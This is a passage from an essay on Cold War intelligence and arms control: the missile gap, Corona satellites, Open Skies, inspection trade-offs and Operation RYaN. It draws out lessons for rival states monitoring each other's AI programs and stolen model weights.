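Estia gains from the spying too, because it suffers fewer attacks. Jelnov and colleagues found the same in a more detailed model, where a state decides whether to build a nuclear bomb and whether to let in inspectors. Its enemy has an intelligence source of known accuracy and decides whether to attack. The more accurate the source, the less often the enemy attacks, so the watched state can gain by leaking information to its enemy. Schelling made the same point about radar with his padlock example.

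In their numerical example, the enemy attacks 73 percent of the time, far more often than in the small game. Nine times out of ten, the watched state would rather suffer an attack than open its facilities, perhaps because giving in would humiliate its leaders. It values a bomb far above any other outcome, and its enemy's source is right 80 percent of the time. If the state refuses inspection, the enemy attacks 37.5 percent of the time even when there is no bomb and the source correctly reports this. Such a report does little to reassure the enemy, which knows that the state is eager to build and that the source misses one bomb in five.

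If the source in that example is right 90 percent of the time instead of 80, an attack happens only about 18 percent of the time, according to the formulas that Jelnov and colleagues derive. The state also stops opening its facilities, even when inspection would harm it little, because the enemy's spies now provide enough of the information that inspectors would. Spying can therefore make a state less willing to offer cooperation that might replace spying.

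A later paper, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2018), considers a state with no bomb that might want to win support at home and abroad by provoking an attack. An enemy with accurate intelligence may still attack such a state.

These models save the argument about AI only if Estia knows, or at least expects, that Norland is watching. If Norland steals a copy of an AI model and Estia never suspects, the theft can change what Norland believes but can't discourage Estia from building anything. The simple threshold example then applies, and the theft may cause an attack as easily as prevent one. The need for Estia to know or expect the spying is a problem for the argument, because spies usually try to keep their successes secret, and a state that learns of a theft will probably try to prevent the next one.

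Estia also has to be able to give up the dangerous program without losing too much. A government can decide not to build a nuclear bomb and still run nuclear power stations. It may be harder to keep an AI model from becoming dangerous without also giving up the commercial and scientific progress its developers want. In the small game with the 80 percent informant, if the program were worth more than 100 to Estia instead of 10, Estia would build it even if Norland attacked after every alarm.

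Norland must also find the program in time and be willing to attack it. In these models, as under MAIM, the threat of attack keeps the peace. If Estia thought Norland would never attack, it could build openly.

Secrecy can sometimes discourage a dangerous program. Jelnov and colleagues contrast their work with a 2008 model by Baliga and Sjöström, in which the stronger state may want to attack only if the weaker state has no bomb to deter it. The weaker state can then protect itself by keeping its enemy unsure whether it has a bomb, and this uncertainty makes it less likely to build one. If Norland feared that Estia's AI could retaliate, a spy who found that Estia had no such AI might remove Norland's reason not to attack.

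But when Estia expects to be seen and can tolerate holding back, losing access creates a danger that the threshold example leaves out. Suppose Norland has had the 80 percent informant for years and Estia then shuts him out. In the small game, Estia is now more tempted to build, and the chance of a dangerous program rises from one in 13 to one in four. Norland can work this out without new evidence or planning for the worst. Once both sides have adjusted, Norland attacks half the time, up from about 9 percent.

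## The missile gap and what aerial and satellite photographs changed

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. They called this the missile gap. Soviet secrecy strengthened the belief. American photographs later showed that the Soviet force was a small fraction of the size forecasters had predicted. The episode is probably the Cold War's best example of spying that brought good news.

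### Guessing at bombers and missiles

The missile gap followed an earlier scare about Soviet bombers. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American observers counted 28 Bisons, new jet bombers meant to carry nuclear weapons as far as the United States. According to a widely repeated story, there were only 18, and ten of them flew past twice. By 1956, official American forecasts of the Soviet heavy bomber force in 1960 reached about 800 aircraft.

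That summer, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began sending U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union. They flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, and their photographs of air bases showed no such build-up. An American estimate from October 1972, since declassified and published by The Black Vault, still put the Soviet force at only 195 heavy bombers and tankers. But the U-2 was secret, so the public didn't hear about the 1956 findings, and the Cold War Museum describes members of Congress who couldn't understand why the CIA had suddenly lowered its figures.

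Missiles caused more alarm because they arrived quickly and nothing could stop them. In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In October, it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies had expected the Soviets to have ten ICBMs ready for use in 1960 or 1961. In November, the agencies moved the date up to 1959, according to a history published by George Washington University.

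The National Security Archive's *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (2020) attributes the uncertainty of early assessments to American analysts' lack of timely and accurate data. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took advantage of this in February 1959 by announcing that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. That June, a CIA paper treated his claim as fact, according to an internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

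Analysts could at least count test flights, because radar and radio receivers outside the Soviet Union picked them up. A panel of experts advising the CIA had expected 20 to 30 flights between November 1958 and July 1959. When it met in August 1959, there had been only 15. The panel decided that the Soviet program was moving at a deliberate pace, but it still thought as many as 400 to 500 missiles could be ready by late 1962.

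The table compares the joint forecast that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with their estimate of September 1961. It omits the estimates they made in between. The last column shows the number of launchers the CIA later concluded the Soviets had.

| Date | Forecast of February 1960 | Estimate of September 1961 | Air Force dissent, September 1961 | Actual ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
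| Mid-1960 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 10–25 | about 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | – | about 100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

The agencies also disagreed among themselves. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a CIA paper from May 1961, lists the previous year's forecasts for mid-1961. The Air Force had expected 200 missiles on launchers, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50. The Air Force had a financial interest in a large Soviet threat, since it would get much of the money spent to counter one. But even the lowest forecast was more than twelve times the actual number.

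Most of the error came from one plausible inference. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, so American analysts assumed that they would deploy it widely. But the missile was so unwieldy that the Soviet government put it at a single operational base and waited for better designs. Better information about the tests wouldn't have revealed this decision.

Analysts also looked for the bases. By April 1960, a working group had examined about 95 places where the Soviets might be putting missiles. It could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan and rated four other sites as possible. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated from American experience that a large deployment might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, who should have left plenty of traces. The Air Force replied that the bases were in areas nobody had photographed.

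Neither side had enough evidence to settle this argument. One good photograph can prove that a missile base exists, but an analyst can rule out hidden bases only with pictures of everywhere they could be. Until analysts had those pictures, anyone planning for the worst could keep assuming that there were more bases in the places not yet photographed.

### What the cameras covered

The National Security Archive counts 23 U-2 flights over Soviet territory by the end of April 1960. They had photographed the main missile test centers but not most of the areas where the Soviets might have deployed missiles. Coverage was limited partly for political reasons. Soviet radar had tracked the first flight, Moscow had protested within days, and President Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the missile gap controversy. The flights ended for good in May 1960, when the Soviets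 shot down a U-2.

By then the CIA and the Air Force had nearly finished Corona, a satellite that took photographs on film and dropped the film back to Earth in a capsule. Only 12 of its first 30 missions were productive (Ruffner 1995, *Corona*). But on 19 August 1960, an Air Force plane caught a capsule near Hawaii whose film covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. Analysts found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites on it. The first camera could only make out objects at least about 40 feet across, which was enough to find a large base but not to see whether it was ready for use.

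One satellite film did not settle how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few. The official estimate in June was still 50 to 100. That summer, views within the intelligence agencies ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a memorandum published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Penkovsky was right, but the agencies cut the estimate only after more satellite pictures supported his report.

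*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the new estimate issued on 21 September 1961, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. The agencies now had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBM bases were most likely, and many suspected sites were empty. The low figure allowed for only a token force, and the high figure for a few bases that the cameras had missed. Air Force intelligence disagreed and estimated about 50.

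The good news was only about missiles that could reach the United States. The same photographs showed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of America's allies in Europe. The agencies had given essentially the same figure in June, and they were now more confident of it.

### What the correction changed in Washington

The lower number mattered most in a crisis. If the Soviets had had 140 to 200 launchers in 1961, they might have been able to destroy many American bombers on the ground. American commanders would then have had a reason to send the bombers off on an uncertain warning, as in Schelling's example of the radar operator. According to the September estimate, the actual Soviet force gravely threatened some American cities but posed only a limited threat to the nuclear forces based in the United States. A president who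 believes this can take the time to check whether an alarm is false.

But the photographs also made an American first strike look more practical. They showed where many of the Soviet ICBM sites were. There were few sites, and although anti-aircraft missiles guarded them, the sites weren't built to withstand a nuclear explosion. Ruffner reports that Corona's pictures of air defenses also helped planners at the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's long-range bombers, choose routes into and out of the Soviet Union.

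That summer, Khrushchev was threatening to end Western rights of access to West Berlin. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, a memorandum by the White House aide Carl Kaysen dated 5 September 1961, questioned whether the American war plan, which was essentially a plan for retaliation, suited the crisis. As an alternative, it outlined a small surprise attack by bombers on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. Kennedy never ordered one. But nobody could have planned such an attack with much confidence against 200 launchers in unknown places, so the information that made Americans less afraid also gave them a new option for attacking.

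The missile gap is weaker evidence that spying stops preventive attacks, because the United States doesn't seem to have been close to launching one. Eisenhower's government had formally rejected preventive war in January 1955, before the first U-2 flight. When fear of Soviet missiles grew, the government mostly responded by spending more on its own weapons.

The United States kept building missiles after the estimate was corrected. Kennedy had ordered more in early 1961, and by the end of the decade the country had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. The new estimate may have kept the total from going higher. According to Gresham, a writer of popular military history, the Strategic Air Command had pressed for about 10,000 Minutemen. By several accounts, some White House advisers thought far fewer than 1,000 would be enough, but Robert McNamara, the secretary of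 defense, believed Congress wouldn't accept less.

McNamara gave his own explanation in a speech in September 1967. He said that the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs in 1961, as the photographs had shown, but could have built many more within a few years. He had no evidence that it planned to, but he thought a planner had to prepare for "the worst plausible case". He said that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States wouldn't have needed so large an arsenal.

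His fear was reasonable. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says that American forecasters in the 1960s failed to recognize how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force. By October 1972, the Soviet Union had about 1,527 ICBM launchers. Analysts had overestimated the Soviet build-up when they had few photographs, then underestimated it when they had many. A state could likewise know exactly how good its rival's current AI model was and still be badly wrong about the next one.

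### Johnson's remark and Gaddis's claim

In January 1960, Senator Lyndon Johnson chaired a hearing on the missile gap and asked why the CIA had changed how it measured the Soviet threat. In March 1967, as president, he told an audience in Nashville that satellite photography alone was worth ten times what the whole space program had cost. He said the government now knew from the photographs how many missiles the enemy had, that its earlier guesses had been far off, and that it had been building things and harboring fears unnecessarily.

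Johnson's remark is good evidence that photographs can correct an exaggerated fear, since he had done much to publicize the missile gap. It is weaker evidence that the photographs saved money, because most of the American missile build-up came after Corona had begun to work. Johnson also did not say that the photographs had prevented an attack.

In *The Long Peace*, a 1986 article on why the superpowers had not fought each other since 1945, the historian John Lewis Gaddis suggested that the "reconnaissance revolution" might rival the invention of nuclear weapons in importance. Both sides could now watch each other's forces much more closely than great powers had before, so neither could easily prepare a surprise attack in secret. Each could also check whether the other was keeping to agreements on long-range weapons, which was one reason they could sign such agreements in 1972.

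Gaddis's evidence that reconnaissance helped arms control is strong, because a government is unlikely to accept a limit on missiles if it can't count the other side's. It is harder to show that reconnaissance helped keep the peace, because he lists it among several causes, including nuclear weapons themselves, and any of the others might have been enough. The superpowers also avoided war for fifteen years before the first Corona film, and they came closest to it in October 1962, two years after American satellites began taking photographs.

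### What exposure did to Khrushchev

Khrushchev knew how few ICBMs he had. As long as the Americans overestimated the number, he could use the imaginary missiles to put pressure on Berlin, and the Americans had a reason not to attack. Satellite photographs weakened this protection by secretly showing the Americans that the real number was small, and the United States then told him what it knew.

On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. He didn't mention satellites. Time's *Our Real Strength*, which printed extracts from the speech, called it the administration's sternest warning yet to the Soviet Union and reported that Kennedy had approved it.

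In a 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric said the speech had two purposes, one concerning the Soviet Union and access to Berlin and the other concerning talks with America's NATO allies. In another part of the interview, published by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, he recalled that he and McNamara had realized as early as February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favor. McNamara told reporters, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap.

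Gilpatric's speech probably did not end the danger over Berlin. Khrushchev had withdrawn his deadline for a Berlin settlement on 17 October, four days before it, and American and Soviet tanks faced each other in the city a week after it.

Seven months later, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time, connected the two events in his 1967 book *To Move a Nation*. He wrote that Soviet leaders already knew the Americans were stronger, but were frightened to learn that the Americans knew it too.

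The numbers make this plausible. Khrushchev had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but he had hundreds of launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach it only if he moved them closer. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962, and the plan for Cuba called for 40 launchers, so the deployment would have roughly doubled the number of its land-based missiles that could hit the United States. It would also have been much quicker than waiting for new ICBMs. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power as well as protecting Cuba.

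Other historians give more weight to Khrushchev's fear for Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), emphasize Khrushchev's worry that he might lose his new ally. In *We Now Know* (1997), Gaddis argues that Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect the Cuban revolution and help it spread. But Khrushchev could have defended the island with troops and short-range weapons, so this explanation doesn't fully account for why he sent missiles that could reach Washington.

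A third explanation is that Khrushchev was copying the Americans, who had put similar missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. A fourth is that he wanted a stronger bargaining position over Berlin. Gilpatric leaned towards the fourth. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he said that he had seen the missiles as a tactical step that would complicate American efforts in NATO and the Berlin crisis, rather than as a major strategic move.

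Khrushchev probably had several of these reasons at once, and it is hard to separate the effect of the exposure from the effect of the weakness itself. The growing American missile force would have worried him even if Gilpatric had stayed silent. Khrushchev also decided to send the missiles seven months after the speech, so other events may have influenced him. The speech probably made his position more urgent, but there is little evidence that he would have kept the missiles at home without it.

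The Cuban missile crisis complicates the argument. In October 1962, a U-2 photographed the missile sites in Cuba before they were all ready. This time the news was worse than Kennedy's advisers had expected, and in Gilpatric's account their first idea was an air strike. He and McNamara then looked for a less drastic response, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade. The early discovery gave Kennedy time to consider a blockade, but it was also why he and his advisers were considering an attack.

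The photographs reassured Kennedy and the officials allowed to see them. After Gilpatric's speech, they probably reassured some allied governments too, although those in Western Europe were still within range of hundreds of Soviet launchers. Air Force intelligence kept to its own higher count of Soviet missiles. Khrushchev had more to fear, because the United States now knew how weak he was and where many of his missiles were. A state whose AI program was less advanced than its rivals believed could be in the same position if those rivals stole its best model. The theft might reassure the rivals, but if the state found out, it might take more risks to catch up.

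## Open Skies and why a state may refuse to be watched

In 1955, Khrushchev rejected an offer to let the superpowers photograph each other from the air. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty protecting American spy satellites, and in 1992 Russia agreed to let foreign aircraft with cameras fly over its bases. Cameras had improved greatly by then, so agreeing to be watched revealed more than it would have in 1955.

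### The offer of 1955

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other photograph their territory. Each side could take all the pictures it liked and study them at home (Eisenhower 1955, *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*). Eisenhower thought this would reduce the fear of surprise attack and prepare the way for disarmament under inspection. The proposal became known as Open Skies.

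Khrushchev replied at the buffet that evening. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (Bohlen, 1955) records the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the plan would only help intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, and would leave both sides' weapons in place. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov that during the war Zhukov would surely have paid a great many rubles for good photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said that was wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides. Eisenhower was describing the information effect of the photographs, while the two Soviet leaders were worried about the targeting effect.

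Eisenhower may not have expected the Soviets to accept. Before he spoke, his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* that the challenge might come as something of a surprise. *Open Skies*, a study of the proposal and its later revival, describes it partly as a test of whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament. Eisenhower also had another way to get the photographs, since the U-2 was within weeks of its first test flight.

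### What the secretive side gives up

The Open Skies offer treated the two countries equally, but the Soviet Union was much more secretive than the United States. Suppose Soviet intelligence already knew where 80 of every 100 American bases were, while American intelligence knew only 20 of every 100 Soviet ones. If each side photographed everything, the Soviets would find 20 more bases and the Americans 80.

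Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote a 1951 CIA report which found that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. The report judged that the United States would gain more incidental information because Soviet society was so closed, although the Soviets would learn a lot about atomic research. According to Coe and Vaynman, an American government paper concluded in 1963 that the main Soviet objection was military, because inspectors could find targets and so make it easier to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike.

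A weak state has more to hide than a strong one, because its enemies may hold back only while they overestimate it. In 1932, the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. It could accept that risk only while other countries didn't know about the shortages. Britain also worried about what its friends would learn. At a cabinet committee the next year, someone warned that inspectors would show France that Britain's promise to protect it from Germany was useless.

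A strong state loses less from an inspection than a weak one does, and may even benefit if its enemy sees that an attack would fail. But strong states have weak spots too, and between the world wars the United States opposed inspections partly because Japan might learn too much about American defenses in the Philippines.

In a treaty signed in 1959, the Soviet Union agreed to inspections in Antarctica, where it had no missile bases. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that it refused inspection elsewhere because of the risks it saw, rather than out of ideology.

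### From the U-2 to protected satellites

For almost four years, Soviet leaders complained about the U-2 flights mostly in private, because a public protest would have shown that they couldn't shoot the planes down. On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile brought one down over the Ural Mountains, and the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, survived.

U.S. officials, assuming the pilot was dead, claimed that a weather plane had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody. Eisenhower took responsibility and defended the flights as a necessary response to Soviet secrecy. At their Paris summit two weeks later, Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower said he had stopped the flights but would not apologize, and the summit collapsed.

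The flight that failed was no more intrusive than the earlier ones, but Khrushchev could no longer ignore the spying once the whole world knew about it. He may also have ended the summit because he had little hope of getting what he wanted on Berlin.

Satellites caused much less trouble. The Soviet Union had sent Sputnik over other countries in 1957 without asking permission, so it was in a poor position to argue that a satellite violates the territory below it. In 1962, it still asked the United Nations to declare that using satellites to gather intelligence was incompatible with the peaceful exploration of space, but it dropped the demand in 1963.

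By then, the Soviet Union had photographic satellites of its own. It also had no easy way to destroy American ones, and the Pentagon had stopped publicizing its launches, so Soviet leaders didn't have to react in public. It's hard to say which of these mattered most. The Soviet government never announced that it had accepted being watched, and its tolerance could have ended whenever it found a good way to interfere with the satellites.

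The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 turned this tolerance into an obligation. The treaty limited each superpower's defenses against ballistic missiles. Under its twelfth article, each side would check the other's compliance using its own national technical means, and would not interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide things from them. A separate agreement on offensive missiles, signed the same day, had the same verification rules.

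These promises protected satellites only when they were used to check compliance, and they didn't require either side to change its normal construction practices to give the other a better view. The treaty didn't define national technical means, and the United States didn't publicly confirm that it had photographic satellites until 1978.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued several aims in negotiating the treaty, including military advantage as well as stability. Each side could accept the other's satellites and still hope to gain an advantage, so the treaty doesn't show that the two governments had come to trust each other.

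### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Coe and Vaynman explain why states accept some kinds of monitoring and refuse others. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, or the watching state won't trust the agreement. But if it reveals too much, that state may prefer to use the information to attack or to build up its own forces. Sometimes any monitoring that would catch cheating also reveals too much.

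In a simplified example with invented numbers, Estia promises not to build a dangerous AI model and lets in Norland's inspectors. Estia gains 10 if it cheats without being caught and loses 30 if Norland catches it. The inspections therefore need at least a 25 percent chance of catching Estia to remove its incentive to cheat.

Keeping the agreement is worth 50 to Norland. An attack without the inspectors' information is worth 20, but the inspectors also learn things that would help an attack. If every ten percentage points of detection make an attack worth 5 more, Norland prefers the agreement until its chance of catching Estia reaches 60 percent. Both sides would therefore accept any chance of detection from 25 to 60 percent.

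If every ten points add 15 instead, Norland would rather attack once its chance of catching Estia passes 20 percent. No agreement can then satisfy both states, because Estia is safe only if that chance is no higher than 20 percent, and Norland can be sure that Estia won't cheat only if it is at least 25 percent.

A larger gain from cheating can also rule out an agreement. If successful cheating is worth 90 to Estia, Norland needs a 75 percent chance of catching it. That is above the 60 percent limit in the first case, so the agreement fails even though the inspectors reveal less that would help an attack. Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, some level of it would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat.

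States can limit arms without inspectors when they can see enough from outside. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies and newspapers. The same governments couldn't agree to limit air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so checking would have required inspectors, who would have seen more than governments were willing to reveal.

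In 1964, the United States proposed freezing both sides' missile forces at their current size, with inspectors to check. The Soviets refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors too. In 1972, the two sides agreed to limit launchers instead of missiles, partly because satellites could count launchers but not missiles.

Inspection methods that reveal less can also help. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. One Soviet factory made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, so American engineers designed an X-ray device for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister. The device showed inspectors little beyond whether a banned missile was leaving.

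The United States had earlier demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it couldn't accept them itself. Critics joked that Soviet inspectors could visit the factory that made Froot Loops cereal.

Coe and Vaynman have better evidence for the American side because fewer internal Soviet discussions are available. Some of their evidence also suggests that officials were protecting themselves rather than their country. In 1986, Marshal Akhromeev, the Soviet chief of staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized some Soviet divisions were. Civilian leaders overruled him because they thought inspections would embarrass the army without making the country much less safe. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the opposition to inspections had mostly been an effort to hide such weaknesses.

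A state that refuses to be watched may be hiding weakness instead of a forbidden weapon. In the 1990s, American officials took Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors as a sign that it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors mainly to protect himself. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the office that ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The Iraqi case is a reason to doubt Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a state confirms its hostility by fortifying its AI project.

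AI programs look hard to monitor under these conditions. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because warships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian ships. A dangerous AI model can run on the same chips as a harmless one. Letting a rival inspect a model's weights would answer many of its questions, but the rival might leave with a copy.

### The treaty of 1992

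President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989, as the Cold War was ending. Members of NATO and the former Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992, three months after the Soviet Union broke up. It took effect in 2002. The timing fits Vaynman's argument in a later book that, according to the New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty caused by political change, such as a new leader or unrest, can make arms control possible.

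The treaty let each member fly unarmed aircraft over the others' territory. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together, while Britain, France and Germany each had to accept up to 12. The treaty allowed cameras that could show details about 30 centimeters across, enough to tell a tank from a truck, but radar images had to be much coarser.

The watched state received at least 72 hours' notice, could inspect the aircraft and had its own people on board. It also received a copy of the pictures, and any other member could buy copies. No member could declare a military base off limits just because it was secret.

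By 1992, American satellites took much better pictures than the Open Skies planes, so the flights told Washington little about Russian forces that it couldn't learn otherwise. The flights were more useful to smaller countries that had no satellites. They also produced pictures that governments could show each other without revealing what their best satellites could do. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, a paper from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists the treaty among several that made the security environment more predictable. This is plausible, but the effect of the flights is hard to separate from that of the better relations of the 1990s.

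The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and did so in November. It complained that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad, Russia's heavily armed territory on the Baltic Sea, and near the Russian border with Georgia. Russia had also refused a flight over a large military exercise in 2019. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia appeared to be using pictures taken under the treaty to help it target American and European infrastructure with precision weapons. Russia denied breaking the treaty.

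Pompeo's complaint resembled Khrushchev's in 1955, though Pompeo spoke for the more open and more powerful side. But Russia had its own satellites and could buy commercial images, so its Open Skies flights probably added little to what it knew about American targets.

Russia left the Open Skies Treaty in December 2021. It had asked the remaining members to promise not to pass pictures of Russia to the United States, and said it hadn't received satisfactory guarantees. Without such a promise, Washington might have kept getting pictures of Russia while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. A state may put up with a rival watching it as long as it can watch the rival too.

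### When a hidden missile is easier to find

A nuclear-armed state can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. It can put missiles in hardened silos, which are underground launchers built to withstand a nearby explosion, or keep them moving on trucks and submarines. An attack aimed at these weapons is called counterforce. Photographs that reveal a silo do limited harm if the enemy can't destroy it, but they become more dangerous as the enemy's weapons improve.

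Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that greater accuracy and better sensors are making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. At those rates, one warhead fired at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. If failures were independent, two warheads per silo would leave about two intact at the 2017 rate.

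Lieber and Press think sensors are having a similar effect on mobile missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile launchers. Since then, the United States has gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and it can process their data faster.

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues that the hunt for hidden missiles was already more successful during the Cold War than many experts believed. It describes American programs that tracked Soviet submarines using underwater microphones and intercepted radio signals, and others that searched for mobile missiles on land. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) reports that American naval strategy in the 1980s explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines, partly to put pressure on Moscow in a crisis,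 so American planners did intend to use such intelligence in a war.

However, finding some submarines some of the time does not mean being able to destroy all of them at once. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises Long and Green's research but expects critics to object to its frequent reliance on words such as "likely" and "could have". Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, say that Lieber and Press give no sound technical reason to think that American missile submarines have become vulnerable. Lieber and Press themselves say that a state can still build a force that would survive an attack, though they expect powerful countries to manage this and weaker ones to struggle.

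A nuclear force can discourage an attack even if it might not survive one. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the optimists' view that a small chance of nuclear retaliation has a large deterrent effect. An attacker that expects to destroy 95 of 100 missiles must still expect five to survive. It would also have to be confident that its intelligence was right about all of the other 95 at the same moment.

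Better surveillance threatens a country with a few dozen missiles more than it threatens the United States. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) describes mobile missiles as the foundation of deterrence for the newer nuclear states in Asia and the Middle East. If such a state thinks a rival can find its missiles, it may disperse them earlier in a crisis or let local commanders decide when to fire. Either step may put the rival in more danger, even though its leaders know more.

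### Covert, tolerated and agreed observation

A state under covert observation may not know it is being watched. If it doesn't know, it can't correct the observer's false impressions, and fear of being seen can't restrain it. The U-2 was only partly covert, because the Soviet government could use radar tracks to work out roughly which bases the plane had photographed.

A state that tolerates satellites can often predict when they will pass, and it can estimate from its own satellite pictures what its rival can see. It can therefore deliberately show its rival things. After the superpowers agreed in 1991 to cut their bomber forces, the United States chopped up old B-52s and left the pieces in the Arizona desert so that satellites could confirm that the bombers had been destroyed.

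Under the Open Skies Treaty, the watched state got the same pictures as its rival, so it knew what the aircraft had photographed. It could still misjudge what its rival concluded from them or had learned from secret sources.

If Norland secretly copies Estia's weights, Estia knows none of this. Even if it discovers the theft a year later, it has to guess what Norland's engineers tested and what they told their government.

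## Whether spying can reveal intentions

Satellite photographs can show how many missiles a rival has, but not whether its leaders plan to fire them. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders could see that American forces were improving but were less sure what the improvements were for. They had an agent inside NATO headquarters, and the British had one inside the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. When NATO rehearsed a nuclear war in November 1983, each agent was in a position to tell one side what the other intended.

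### Operation RYaN

RYaN stands for the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. The National Security Archive has published KGB reports that confirm the operation existed and describe its aim as preventing the enemy from suddenly starting a war. The top Soviet commanders had come of age during the Second World War and remembered the German surprise attack of 1941. The United States was now about to put Pershing 2 missiles in West Germany and was building long-range missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet launchers and command posts.

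The KGB drew up lists of possible signs of a coming Western attack. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), mentions full parking lots at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, large blood drives, museums packing away their exhibits and the mass slaughter of livestock. In February 1983, the KGB sent its first instructions to some of its offices abroad.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that these offices had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. In 1985, he told his debriefers that the London office had ignored the requests until it saw that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983, it sent some reports that he later thought might have added to the alarm, although he had never believed in the threat himself. This account comes from a 1989 memorandum by the American general Leonard Perroots, reprinted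 in an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. An officer presumably risked little by passing on a rumor, but keeping quiet meant disobeying an order and taking the blame if an attack came.

Reports like these can mislead a headquarters even if nobody lies. Suppose analysts in Moscow think the chance of an attack is 1 percent. Ten offices then each report a sign that is twice as likely before an attack as in an ordinary week. If the reports are independent, each one doubles the odds, and together they raise the chance to 91 percent. But if the offices would have sent the same reports in any week because Moscow had asked for them, the reports are not evidence of an attack and the chance is still 1 percent.

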